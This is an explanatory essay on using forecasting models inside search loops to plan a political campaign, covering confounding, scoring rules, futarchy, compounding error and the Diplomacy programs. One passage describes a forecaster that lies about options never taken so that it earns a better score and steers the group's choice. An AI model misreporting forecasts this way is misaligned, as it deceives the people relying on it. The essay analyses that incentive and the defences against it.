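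A little luck causes limited error over a few steps. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) bounds the error in nearly predictable environments, and the bound includes a term εH², where H is the number of steps and ε is the chance that a step turns out unexpectedly. Total reward in the proof is at most H, so the bound is useless once ε × H reaches 1, for example with 20 steps and a 5% chance of a surprise at each. Political campaigns surely have more surprises than that.

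Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, describe another way copying winners fails. Suppose an expert trader knows whether a stock is about to rise or fall and always profits. A model trained only on the trades and profits learns that both buying and selling lead to profit. When the model trades in the expert's place, it buys or sells at random and predicts a profit either way.

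Douglas and colleagues show that retraining the model on the results of its own actions eventually corrects such errors. For a single choice, like the one between ticket and shop, each round of acting and retraining multiplies an action's weight by its success rate. One round would cut the share of lottery tickets from two-thirds to 0.04%. But this method requires many real attempts with known results, and the water group has only one legislature.

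Conditioning on success is a good way to propose actions, even when it is a bad way to choose one. If the forecaster gives ten answers about what people who made £50,000 did, the coverage formula gives a 98% chance that at least one is the repair shop. With ten answers about what people did in general, the chance is about 0.1%. The loop can then estimate how likely each action is to succeed and reject the tickets.

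### Does learning to predict improve the proposals?

In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (September 2026) tested whether learning what actions do also helps a system propose better ones. They used the small language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the text games ALFWorld, which consists of household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin, and ScienceWorld, which consists of simple science experiments.

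Their training never rewarded the model for completing a task. The model saw a situation and an action and had to predict what the game would show next. It wrote eight predictions each time, and training made those with higher rewards more likely. Che and colleagues compared four conditions:

- Base: no further training.
- True observations: a reward when the prediction closely matched what the game really showed next.
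- Mismatched observations: a reward for matching what the game had shown at some other, unrelated step.
- Random rewards: a coin flip decided the reward, whatever the prediction.

Another AI model then judged the accuracy of 1,200 predictions in each game. To measure task success, Che and colleagues gave every model 64 attempts at each task. Pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt, and pass@64 is the share of tasks that the model solved at least once, so it directly measures coverage. In ALFWorld they ran the tests twice, once with a list of the actions available at each step and once without it.

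| ALFWorld | Prediction accuracy | Pass@1, list | Pass@64, list | Pass@1, no list | Pass@64, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 0.02% | 1.1% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 9.0% | 52.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.5% | 70.8% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% | 74.1% |

With the list, the model trained on true observations had the best pass@1, although its advantage over the model trained on mismatched observations disappeared by eight attempts. Knowing the effects of actions apparently helped it a little in choosing among supplied options. Without the list, the model trained on true observations predicted best but solved the fewest tasks of the three trained models. It solved 52.9%, compared with 74.1% for the model trained on random rewards.

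ScienceWorld, which provides no list, showed the same order for pass@64:

| ScienceWorld | Prediction accuracy | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 36.7% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| True observations | 71.7% | 1.7% | 11.5% |
| Mismatched observations | 10.1% | 1.1% | 14.5% |
| Random rewards | 33.9% | 1.3% | 16.0% |

With 200 tasks, the difference between true observations and random rewards is only nine tasks, so the ALFWorld result is the more convincing one.

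Much of the models' improvement in ALFWorld probably came from learning to write commands that the game accepts. Without the list, the base model failed to carry out any action in 98% of its steps. This fell to 65% after training on true observations, 56% with random rewards and 50% with mismatched observations. Even without the list, the prompt named eleven types of action, such as "open" and "heat", so the model mostly had to fill in the right objects, whereas a political strategist's difficulty is thinking of the action at all.

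The trained models also repeated themselves less. Without the list, the base model spent 66% of its steps in loops, compared with 11% after training on true observations and 5% after training with random rewards. Less repetition means more distinct attempts, which raises coverage even if no single attempt is better.

Random rewards probably help by bringing out abilities the model already has, which is also how *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) interprets similar results in mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the debate over the cause and finds it unsettled. A mathematical version of Qwen2.5 gained 21.4 points on one test from random rewards, while models from the Llama and OLMo2 families gained little or got worse. Che and colleagues used only Qwen models, so their random-reward result may not apply to other models.

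The finding that true observations do worst without a list is also less solid than it appears in the table. Che and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a different training method, in which a copy of the model sees the answer and guides the model being trained. With that method, pass@64 without the list was higher with true observations (44.9%) than with mismatched ones (40.2%). Their error bars for pass@64 come from resampling the tasks, so they don't show how much the results would vary across repeated training runs of the same model.

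The audit is evidence against the idea that better prediction automatically brings better proposals. But it trains one small model to act and never runs a separate search over a forecaster. A search that took its candidate actions from elsewhere and used the most accurate of these models to forecast the outcome of each might have done well, and the results with the list are weak evidence that it would.

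### When the forecaster can also propose

A general-purpose language model can both write plans and forecast their results, so one model can do the two jobs with different prompts. Such a model can always produce some candidates, so it easily meets the weakest form of the third premise. Whether p is high enough depends on the problem. The measured rates come from mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check success, and they are weak evidence about p for a lobbying campaign. Still, people have written a great deal about lobbying, and a model trained on that writing should at least suggest meeting the governor.

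The premise is demanding only for a system that outputs nothing but probabilities. A drought model, for example, can't generate options such as planting different crops. A forecasting service that accepts any question but returns only a number is an intermediate case. A user could ask it whether, if the bill passed, the decisive step probably took place in the legislature, then whether it involved the governor, and so on. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million plans, but someone has to think of the questions, and the answers favour long shots that many people try, as they did with the lottery.

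It would be easier to connect the service to a language model that writes the candidates. The combination might plan well, but it could never choose a plan that the language model didn't write. If the forecaster modeled politics far better than the language model did, much of that advantage would go unused, because the plans it would have rated highest would never be submitted to it.

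## Forecasting an action that is seen and one that is taken

Even with a good list of candidate actions, the water group can choose badly if it trusts a forecaster that is exactly right about how often bills pass. The second premise requires forecasts of what the group's own choice would cause, and statistics on past bills may not provide them.

Suppose a lobbyist offers, for a fee, to get the group a meeting with the committee chair. The group has records of 1,000 past bills, and the earlier forecasts don't apply in this example. Half of the bills had strong support among legislators, and 80% of them passed. The other half had weak support, and 20% of them passed. Chairs prefer to spend their time on bills that are likely to pass, so they held a meeting for 90% of the strong bills and 10% of the weak ones. The meetings had no effect on whether the bills passed.

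| | Meeting | No meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 360 of 450 passed (80%) | 40 of 50 passed (80%) |
| Weak support | 10 of 50 passed (20%) | 90 of 450 passed (20%) |
| All bills | 370 of 500 passed (74%) | 130 of 500 passed (26%) |

So P(pass | meeting) is 74% and P(pass | no meeting) is 26%. A search loop that compares these two figures will choose to pay the lobbyist, because the meeting appears to add 48 percentage points. But this lobbyist can get a meeting for any bill, so the meeting is no longer a sign of strong support. If the group's bill is as likely to have strong support as weak support, P(pass | do(meeting)) is 50%, the same as without the meeting.

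Ordinary scoring encourages the mistake, because a meeting is a good clue to whether a bill will pass and a forecaster that uses it scores better. A forecaster that gives every bill 50% has an average Brier score of 0.25, while one that answers 74% or 26%, depending on whether there was a meeting, scores 0.19 (lower is better).

The same problem can make a good action look bad. Suppose testimony from residents raises any bill's chances by 10 points, but campaigners mostly arrange it when they are in trouble, for 90% of weak bills and 10% of strong ones. Then 36% of the bills with testimony pass, against 74% of those without. The loop would forecast 74% for the meeting and 36% for the testimony, and so rank the meeting far higher. For a group choosing between them, the true chances are 50% with the meeting and 60% with the testimony. Both forecasts are accurate for bills where the action is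 merely observed, but each is 24 points off as an estimate of what would happen if the group took the action.

### Holding support fixed

This is confounding, in which a common cause, here support, influences both the action and the outcome. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains the remedy with an example from Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed the do-notation. The time of year affects how long a farmer runs a sprinkler and how much it rains, and both the sprinkler and the rain make the pavement slippery. A diagram of this has an arrow from each cause to its effect. If somebody sets the sprinkler by hand, the season no longer affects how long it runs, so one deletes the arrow from season to sprinkler and keeps all the others. In the water campaign, the lobbyist deletes the arrow from support to meeting.

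The calculation that follows from this is called back-door adjustment:

P(pass | do(meeting)) = P(pass | meeting, strong) × P(strong) + P(pass | meeting, weak) × P(weak) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The observational figure of 74% averages the same two pass rates with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the shares of strong and weak bills among those that got a meeting. If the group knows that its own bill has strong support, it can ask for the pass rate among strong bills, which is 80% with or without a meeting.

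The adjustment is impossible if nobody recorded support, which is likely, since party leaders tend to keep their vote counts private. It also fails if chairs never hold meetings about weak bills, because then nobody knows how a weak bill does after a meeting. Whoever makes the adjustment also has to know which variables to hold fixed. If meetings worked by winning over committee members, comparing bills with the same committee vote would hide the effect the group wants to measure.

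The counts aren't enough to answer that last question. In a second, hypothetical legislature, lobbyists arrange meetings for a random half of all bills, and 90% of bills with a meeting then win strong support, compared with 10% of the others. The table for this legislature would match the one above in every cell, but here the meeting itself raises a bill's chances from 26% to 74%. Telling the two legislatures apart requires knowing whether the support came before or after the meeting.

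Pearl arranges questions in three levels, from lowest to highest: association (what one sees), intervention (what happens if one acts) and counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise). Answers at one level don't in general determine answers at a higher one. Pearl concludes that a system that only fits observed data stays at the lowest level, whatever objective it optimises. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes and disputes this conclusion. If Pearl is right, a million more past bills or a better Brier score would not take the forecaster from 74% to 50%. In a few special cases, though, observations alone reveal what causes what, and in others, assumptions from outside the data can supply the missing information.

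### When a model's own action counts as evidence

The expert stock trader in Douglas and colleagues' paper, who always profits because he knows where the price is going, is an extreme case of confounding. In his records, P(profit | buy) is 100%, because he buys only when the price will rise. When a model buys in his place, its purchase is unrelated to where the price is going, so if rises and falls are equally likely, P(profit | do(buy)) is 50%. Because the model predicts a profit from every trade, a search loop that queried it would always prefer trading to doing nothing, and half its trades would lose money.

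*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this error self-delusion and shows how it builds up over repeated choices. In its example, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows which machine is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model then takes over that has all the correct probabilities but lacks the expert's knowledge of which machine is best.

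Suppose the model plays machine 3 and loses. Machine 3 is a third as likely to lose if it is the best machine as if another one is, so the model should lower its odds that machine 3 is the best. But the model also treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, and the expert is six times as likely to play machine 3 if that machine is the best. Six times a third is two, so the odds double after a loss. In one run, the model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. Ortega and colleagues then treated the model's past actions as interventions, so that only the wins and losses counted as evidence. In all three runs of this version, the model tried several machines and ended up playing mostly machine 1.

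Language models can make the same mistake because their own output becomes part of their input as they write. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "Maxwell" as a guess at who wrote a research paper. The rest of the answer builds on that guess because, in the text the model learned from, people who named an author usually knew who it was. A model that drafts a plan for the water group and then forecasts the result in the same text could make this mistake, because once it has written that the chair agreed to a meeting, the text resembles a story about a bill with strong support.

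Ortega and colleagues point out that the problem would remain even if the expert's records contained every possible sequence of actions and results, because the expert's hidden knowledge shaped all of them. Their remedy is for an expert who can see the hidden facts to watch the model and state the action he or she would have taken at each step. This requires a live expert, and they call learning the same thing from recorded demonstrations alone an open problem. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network avoided the difficulty because it learned from Stockfish's scores rather than players' choices.

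### Forecasts that nobody can check

Scoring the forecaster on action-conditional questions could improve its answers, but only the forecast for the action taken can be scored. The water group has only one bill, so if it accepts the amendment, it learns something about the forecast for the amendment, and the forecast for testimony never resolves. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) concludes that standard scoring, applied to whichever option the decision maker takes, doesn't produce truthful reports about all the options.

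Excessive pessimism about an option is harder to discover than excessive optimism. The loop tends to choose options that the forecaster overrates, and the disappointing results accumulate over many decisions. But it never chooses an option that the forecaster is too pessimistic about, so that error can last forever.

A forecaster can even gain by misleading the group. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm, who first treated the problem formally in 2010. Suppose the bill has a 50% chance of passing if the group brings residents to testify and a 25% chance if it publishes a report. If the forecaster gives both figures honestly, the group chooses testimony, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster instead claims 20% for testimony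 and 25% for the report, the group publishes the report. The expected score then improves to 0.19, because an event with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance. The 25% forecast is correct, and nobody tests the false 20% forecast because the residents never testify.

A model trained on an archive of past cases has no such incentive, since its answers can't change what people did. The incentive appears when a developer trains the model on the results of decisions guided by its own forecasts.

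One solution is to choose partly at random. Suppose the group takes the option with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other option 10% of the time, and divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the option it took. The group tests the less likely option only one time in ten but then multiplies the score by ten, so on average both forecasts count in full. Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed this rule in 2011. Under it, the honest forecaster in the example has an expected penalty of 0.44 and the liar has one of 0.53. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), the decision maker can heavily favour the best-looking option as long as every option has some chance of being chosen.

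This requires the group to be willing to do things it expects to work badly, such as running the attack advertisements. A loop with a thousand candidate plans would also have to give most of them a tiny chance of being chosen. A plan with one chance in a thousand has its score multiplied by a thousand when it is chosen, so it would take a very long time for skill to outweigh luck.

Another solution is to reward the forecaster according to how well the chosen action turns out. It then does best by getting the group to choose the best option. Boeken and colleagues note that this doesn't make the forecasts accurate, because any set of forecasts that ranks the best option first earns the same reward. Adding a small reward for accuracy makes the forecast for the chosen option accurate, as long as the addition is too small to make a worse option worth recommending. But if the group always takes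 the option that looks best, no scoring rule can force accurate forecasts about the others.

That may be good enough for a one-step choice, since the group only needs the right option to rank first. But a forecaster trained this way gives whatever answers lead to the best results. It would then be doing the planning itself rather than passively forecasting, and the loop would only carry out its recommendations.

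People who supply forecasts often care which decision is made. The farmers' association may know best how the amendment would affect the vote, but it also wants the amendment. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) designs payments meant to give even these experts a reason to forecast honestly.

### The dispute over futarchy

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 1999 that organisations should consult decision markets, in which people bet on what will happen under each option and get their money back for the options not taken. He calls government by such markets futarchy. Futarchy is a search loop with a crowd as the forecaster, and its critics and defenders disagree about whether the prices forecast the effects of taking an option or only what to expect on seeing it taken.

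In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues that prices in conditional prediction markets reflect P(Y | A), while a decision requires P(Y | do(A)). Suppose Tesla's board wants to know whether to fire Elon Musk, and traders have heard rumours that the chair hates him. If she fires him, the rumours are probably true, and she may go on to harm the company in other ways. Traders would therefore bet on a low share price if he is fired, even if the firing itself would help. Anders_H's *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) had made the same objection with an invented case in which Kim Jong-Un's hold on power affected both an American election and the risk of a nuclear attack.

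Letting the market make the decision doesn't automatically help. Dynomight imagines a market that flips whichever of two coins has the higher price. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it's heads, so coin A is the slightly better choice. But suppose traders expect to learn which way coin B lands before the market closes. If it always lands heads, its price will rise, the market will flip it, and anyone who bought early will win. If it always lands tails, its price will fall, the market will flip coin A instead, and early buyers of B will get their money back. Early traders should therefore pay close to a dollar for a bet on B that pays a dollar for heads. In the notation used here, P(heads | flip B) is close to 100% and P(heads | do(flip B)) is 59%.

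*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* recounts that a user of the play-money site Manifold tried this, and traders did bid coin B far above coin A.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that such prices are badly biased. He attributes the bias to a particular order of events, in which traders set the prices, new information comes out, and somebody then uses that information to decide. In *Decision Selection Bias* he argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the prices lack. He therefore wants insiders to trade, and wants market prices to determine the decision at a time announced in advance. If the right time is unclear, the market can be used at each possible time to choose between coin A, coin B and waiting. He also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that the market would have accepted,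 though he acknowledges that this ensures good estimates only of what happens when a proposal is rejected.

Dynomight is right that nothing in the betting rules turns P(Y | A) into P(Y | do(A)), and proves that no payout scheme that cancels bets on untaken options can always reward honest bids. Bidders may disagree about what would have happened in the cancelled cases, but those disagreements never affect payouts. Hanson is also right that the two probabilities are equal when the decision reveals nothing new, and an organisation can often arrange that.

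Hanson's condition is encouraging for search loops. A program that chooses only from the forecasts has no private information, so its choice can't be a sign of anything the forecaster doesn't know. A forecaster that took this into account would give the meeting 50%. But the forecaster learned from past cases in which committee chairs and traders acted on information missing from the records. If the forecaster is a language model, the group can at least include the reason for the action in the query, such as that the meeting takes place only because a lobbyist sells meetings to anyone who pays. Only tests can show how reliably language models use such information.

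Neither this wording nor random choice helps much with actions that other people take. In the discussion of *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, one participant wanted to know the chance of losing in court if Apple sued. The participant can't make Apple decide at random, and if Apple sues, it probably knows it has a good case.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can change what it forecasts. Boeken and colleagues use a simplified epidemic in which the government orders social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and distancing always works. If the forecast is 90%, the government orders distancing and there are few infections. If it is 10%, the government does nothing and there are many. So no forecast between 0 and 100% is correct.

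Conditional forecasts solve this problem. "Many infections without distancing, few with it" stays correct whatever the government does in response. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works as long as the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. If we know only which things can influence which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when that condition holds. The questions in a search loop are conditional on actions, so they are less prone to this problem than ordinary questions about the future.

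The condition could fail for the water group if its forecasts leaked. A legislator who reads that the amended bill has a 47% chance might decide to back a likely winner, and the forecast would then affect the vote other than through the group's actions. The proof in the main text also assumes that no hidden cause affects both the action and the outcome, so it doesn't remove the confounding in the meeting example.

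Conditional forecasts still leave the incentive to steer. A traffic forecaster might predict a terrible jam on an unpredictable road, so that drivers take another road where traffic is easy to forecast. To remove the incentive, Boeken and colleagues divide the expected Brier score into two parts. If the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

(p − f)² + p(1 − p).

The first part is the forecaster's error and the second is the difficulty of the question. The method estimates the second part from repeated cases and subtracts it. In the example with the testimony and the report, the honest forecaster and the liar would then both score zero, since each is right about the option the group takes. Lying would no longer improve the forecaster's score, but it wouldn't worsen it either. The method also needs at least two observed results for each action it scores, so it can't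 be used for a campaign for a single bill.

### What passive data can teach

A language model learns from more than tables of bills. Much of what people write is about things somebody tried and what happened, and Lampinen and colleagues argue that the results of an experiment are still experimental evidence when a model only reads about them. Dynomight mentions that people with high levels of vitamin D are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. Those with high levels are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk only a little, if at all. A model trained on reports of those trials can correctly predict the effect of taking the pills, even though it has never given them to anyone.

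This is a strong reply to the view that passive training can never yield interventional forecasts, but it applies only to actions that people have tested in experiments, or to similar cases where the results carry over. Researchers can randomise pills or letters to voters, for example, but few committee chairs would let them randomise meetings.

Text also contains explanations, which can help where experiments are missing. In one of Lampinen and colleagues' tests, an agent learned from an expert who always picked an object that differed from the others in shape, colour and texture, so the examples didn't show which feature mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations about one feature, such as shape, later chose by that feature. Similarly, a news report that a bill "already had the votes" before its sponsors met the chair could correct a forecaster that credits the meeting.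 But the agents followed whichever explanation they had learned from, so a lobbyist's account of a successful campaign, which will probably credit the meetings, could also mislead a forecaster.

Another reply is that modern forecasters see a lot of context. Ortega and colleagues agree that the difference between seeing an action and taking it becomes negligible if the observations reveal enough about the hidden facts. Suppose the forecaster has read news coverage that correctly shows whether a bill's support is strong or weak 90% of the time, regardless of whether there was a meeting. When the coverage shows strong support, the forecaster would still forecast 79% with a meeting and 50% without one, so the context has cut the meeting's false effect from 48 points to 29. With coverage that is right 99% of the time, the false effect is still about five points, larger than the three-point gap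 between the amendment and the testimony in the earlier table. Context therefore helps less when insiders know things that are never reported.

Lampinen and colleagues' experiments support a stronger reply, that passive training can teach a model how to find out what causes what. They built small artificial systems of five variables, A to E, in which some variables affected others. In the training data, an expert first set each variable in turn to see what changed, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. An agent learned to imitate the expert from these records alone. In all of them, D had no influence on E.

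They then put the agent into new systems where D was the strongest influence on E. It ran the experiments, discovered the connection, and scored close to the best possible. Its choices were also closer to the expert's than those of simple rules, such as following correlations or repeating whatever had worked best so far. In a related task, Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, did something similar after four worked examples. It could extend the strategy to a feature that had never mattered in those examples, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

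So a model can learn to experiment without ever having acted. But it must still be able to act when given a new system, and follow-up tests confirmed that observation alone wasn't enough. A loop that only collects forecasts doesn't let the model act, unless the candidate actions include experiments and the program runs them before the main decision. The systems in the study were also tiny, with a handful of variables and no feedback between them, and the agent could run as many trials as it needed. A shop can similarly try two prices next week, but the water group can't hold five trial votes on its bill.

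## Plans of many steps and opponents who respond

A campaign for a bill takes many decisions, and an early one may be useful only if the right ones follow. The farmers' association can also watch the water group and respond. A search loop that only compares the available actions by their forecast effect on the bill's chances can fail for either reason, even if the forecasts are interventional and exactly right about the people the forecaster learned from.

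### The three-cards game

Douglas and colleagues use a three-round game to illustrate the trouble with later moves. The player lays down a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win. A sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes next. Every other sequence loses.

Suppose a forecaster has learned from players who pick every card at random. It gives a player who starts with a heart a 1/2 chance of winning and one who starts with a diamond a 1/4 chance, because a random player adds the two more diamonds needed to win only a quarter of the time. Both forecasts are correct. A one-step loop that compares them plays a heart and wins half its games, although playing three diamonds wins every time.

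The forecaster's 1/4 chance of winning after a first diamond is right for somebody who plays the rest of the game at random, but wrong for the loop. If the loop started with a diamond, it would next compare a 1/2 chance of winning with a second diamond to no chance with a heart, then certainty to no chance, and it would win. Confounding doesn't cause this mistake, since random players have no hidden reasons for their choices.

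The loop can avoid the mistake by querying whole plans. There are 2³ = 8 sequences of three cards. The forecaster gives 100% for three diamonds, 50% for each of the four sequences that start with a heart, and 0% for the other three. Eight queries to the same forecaster are therefore enough to find the perfect plan.

Douglas and colleagues call the underlying problem predictor-policy incoherence, the mismatch between how well the model predicts an average player from its training data will do and how well an agent built from the model would do. They measure it by comparing the model's probability for each action with its probability for that action given that the player will win, and adding up the differences over all situations. The measure is zero if conditioning on a win changes none of the probabilities.

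The same thing can happen in politics. Most petitions probably go nowhere because the people who start them stop after fifty signatures. A forecaster that gives a new petition a 2% chance may be right about petitions in general, but a group that is certain it will collect 20,000 signatures should ask about a petition with 20,000 signatures. The group could still be wrong about how many it will collect, since many of the people who stopped at fifty were also certain they would get more.

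Naming the whole plan in the query soon takes too many queries, since 20 rounds allow over a million sequences. The alternative is to have the model play as a winner would and train it on the games it wins, which also corrects the stock-trading model. Among the random players who won, a third started with a diamond, and all of those went on to play three diamonds. A forecaster that learns from players who imitate these winners gives the diamond a 100% chance of winning and the heart 50%, so a one-step loop correctly chooses the diamond after one round of retraining. An agent that only copies winners learns more slowly. It starts with a diamond 1/3 of the time after one round, then 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5 after the next three.

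Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal player and removes the incoherence in the limit, provided the original players sometimes try every action in every situation. They also tested retraining in tic-tac-toe, with a model trained on all 255,168 possible games. When the model moved first against a random opponent and played as a winner would, it averaged 0.71 points per game, counting a draw as half a point. This rose to 0.82 after one round of retraining and 0.83 after two. The measured incoherence fell from 4.5 to 4.0, then rose to 4.6, which is consistent with the proof because the proof covers only the limit.

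Retraining changes the system much more than adding a short program does, though, and it produces a model that has learned to act. If a forecaster becomes a planner only after retraining, we can't attribute the change to the search loop.

### How errors grow

To evaluate a long plan, a forecaster has to predict further ahead. It can do this by predicting the first step, then using that prediction to predict the second, and so on. If each prediction is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all the predictions for a five-step plan are right 77% of the time. For 20 steps, the figure is 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

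Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, measured this growth in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe. They trained two small language models to predict the next board from the current board and all the players' orders. The larger model got the fifth board exactly right 69% of the time when given the true fourth board, but only 13% of the time when it had to build on its own four earlier predictions. That is close to the 15% expected if each of the five steps independently had a 69% chance of being right. Most of the wrong boards were only slightly wrong. A score that gives partial credit for each correctly placed unit fell from 98 to 94 out of 100.

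A standard result in reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma, turns accuracy at each step into a guarantee about a whole plan. Take a plan of H steps that either succeeds or fails, and let p be its true chance of success. Let p̂ be the chance that comes out when one runs the plan inside a model, which predicts each state from the previous state and the action. Finally, let ε be the model's largest one-step error. In every state that the plan might reach, the model's probability for any set of next states is within ε of the truth. Then

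|p̂ − p| ≤ H · ε.

This follows from replacing the real world's steps with the model's, one at a time. Each of the H replacements changes the chance of success by at most ε.

Suppose the water group plans six months ahead with a model that is never off by more than one percentage point per month. The forecast for any plan is then within 6 points of the truth, and by the earlier 2e bound, the chosen plan is within 12 points of the best one on the list. To be sure that the amendment was better than doing nothing, the group in the original example needed an error below 3.5 points, which over six months means less than 0.6 points per month. With 20 steps and an error of 5 points per step, the bound on the forecast error is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. A slightly tighter bound, 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ, gives 64 points, which is 100 minus the 36 above.

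An event forecaster can also skip the intermediate steps and estimate directly whether the bill will pass by December. Ni and colleagues compared the two approaches on 24-hour price movements on Polymarket, a prediction market. The larger of their trained models was given only one trader's orders and predicted whether a price would rise, fall or stay the same. Its direct forecasts were correct 59% of the time and its hour-by-hour forecasts 57%, even though the hourly version received updates on trading along the way. The direct forecast's advantage is small, and one of the two commercial models they tested did much better hour by hour.

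A group that replans after every observation avoids much of the problem, because each new forecast starts from what really happened. In a harder version of the Diplomacy test, where the model was given only one player's orders, its partial-credit score for the fifth board was 55 when it built on its own predictions and 86 when it was given the true fourth board. But replanning can't undo a step such as publicly accepting the amendment, and it doesn't fix predictor-policy incoherence. In the card game, for example, the one-step loop replans after every card, but by then it has already played a heart.

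### Habits and equilibrium

People are harder to predict when they are trying to predict you. Suppose a footballer's chances of scoring a penalty are as follows, with left and right as the kicker sees them.

| | Goalkeeper dives left | Goalkeeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kick left | 50% | 90% |
| Kick right | 90% | 50% |

If a forecaster correctly predicts that a goalkeeper dives right 70% of the time, and kicks score 50% of the time when he dives the correct way and 90% when he doesn't, then a kick to the left scores 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 90 = 78% of the time and a kick to the right scores 62%. A search loop will choose left every time. This is the best reply to the goalkeeper's habit, but once he notices and starts diving left, the kicker scores only 50% of the time.

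A kicker who tosses a coin scores 70% of the time whatever the goalkeeper does. If both toss coins, neither can do better by changing alone, which is the definition of an equilibrium. Compared with tossing a coin, always kicking left gains 8 percentage points per kick before the goalkeeper notices and loses 20 per kick afterwards, so four kicks after the goalkeeper notices cancel the gain from ten kicks before. One compromise is to kick left 60% of the time, which scores 71.6% against the goalkeeper's habit and never less than 66%.

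A program that always takes the option with the highest forecast can't play the equilibrium, which requires being unpredictable. If the goalkeeper tosses a coin, both kicks score 70%, and a program that always breaks the tie the same way becomes predictable, which he can exploit. A different short program can work out the right mixture, but it needs all four numbers in the table, which means a forecast for each combination of the two sides' actions. If the water group and the farmers' association have five options each, that takes 25 queries instead of five, and someone also has to know what the association wants.

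The 70% guarantee depends on having two players with directly opposed interests. With more players, or with partly shared interests, there can be several equilibria. For example, everyone driving on the left is one equilibrium and everyone driving on the right is another, so a visitor has to know which one the locals follow. A planner in such cases has to predict what people will do. This is surely true in a legislature, where an opponent may later become an ally.

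For a single campaign, a best reply to opponents' habits may be good enough. A forecast that testimony gives the bill a 44% chance can already account for their usual response, because opponents also responded in the past cases. The farmers' association has little time to learn the habits of a group that campaigns for one bill. It could learn far more about a program that advised a thousand groups, especially if it could query the program itself.

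### The Diplomacy programs

Diplomacy is the closest historical test of the claim that search turns a forecaster into a strategist. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. A player wins by controlling 18 of the 34 supply centres, which is hard to do without help from other players. A unit has 26 valid orders on average, so three units have about 26³ = 17,576 combinations of orders.

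In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) worked on the version of Diplomacy in which players can't talk. They trained a network on 46,148 online games between humans to predict the orders good players give and each player's final score. They first had the network simply play the orders it predicted. Against six copies of DipNet, an older program that also imitates humans, it scored 20.2%, compared with an equal share of 14.3% among seven players.

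SearchBot adds search over the current turn to the imitator. It takes the most likely orders for each player as candidates, usually five times as many as the player has units. To evaluate them, it simulates two or three rounds of movement in which everyone follows the predicted human moves, then predicts the final scores. It chooses among the candidates by regret matching, which simulates the turn many times and shifts each player's choices towards the actions that would have done better against what the others chose. The result is close to an equilibrium for that turn. SearchBot scored 51.1% against DipNet, more than twice the imitator's score.

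Gray and colleagues also built BRBot, which assumes that everyone else will play the predicted human moves and picks the best reply. BRBot is almost exactly the simple search loop. In the table, one copy of the program on the left plays six copies of the program at the top.

| | DipNet | Imitator | BRBot | SearchBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 20.2% | – | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| BRBot | 67.3% | 69.3% | – | 11.1% |
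| SearchBot | 51.1% | 52.7% | 17.2% | – |

BRBot did better than SearchBot against the two programs with predictable human habits, but scored less than an equal share against six SearchBots. The goalkeeper example works the same way.

In 116 anonymous games against humans, SearchBot scored 26.6% and ranked 17th of 901 players on the site. The top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention played against six identical copies of each program, 35 games per program, to look for weaknesses. They scored 39.1% against DipNet and 22.5% against the imitator, but only 5.7% against SearchBot, even though they played SearchBot last, when they had the most practice.

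These results are the best evidence for the claim. The network learned to predict moves and scores from records of human games, without any trial and error of its own, and the search used those predictions to choose moves. But Diplomacy, like chess, has rules that specify every legal order and determine the next board exactly, and players can see everything except each other's intentions. The forecaster was also trained on tens of thousands of complete games of the same contest, with the score it was supposed to maximise.

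SearchBot has the same weakness as the loop in the card game, because it evaluates its current move as if an ordinary human would play its later turns. Searching over several of its own turns would fix this, but the search grows exponentially with depth. SearchBot still played very well, perhaps because an ordinary good player in Diplomacy will usually follow up a good move sensibly.

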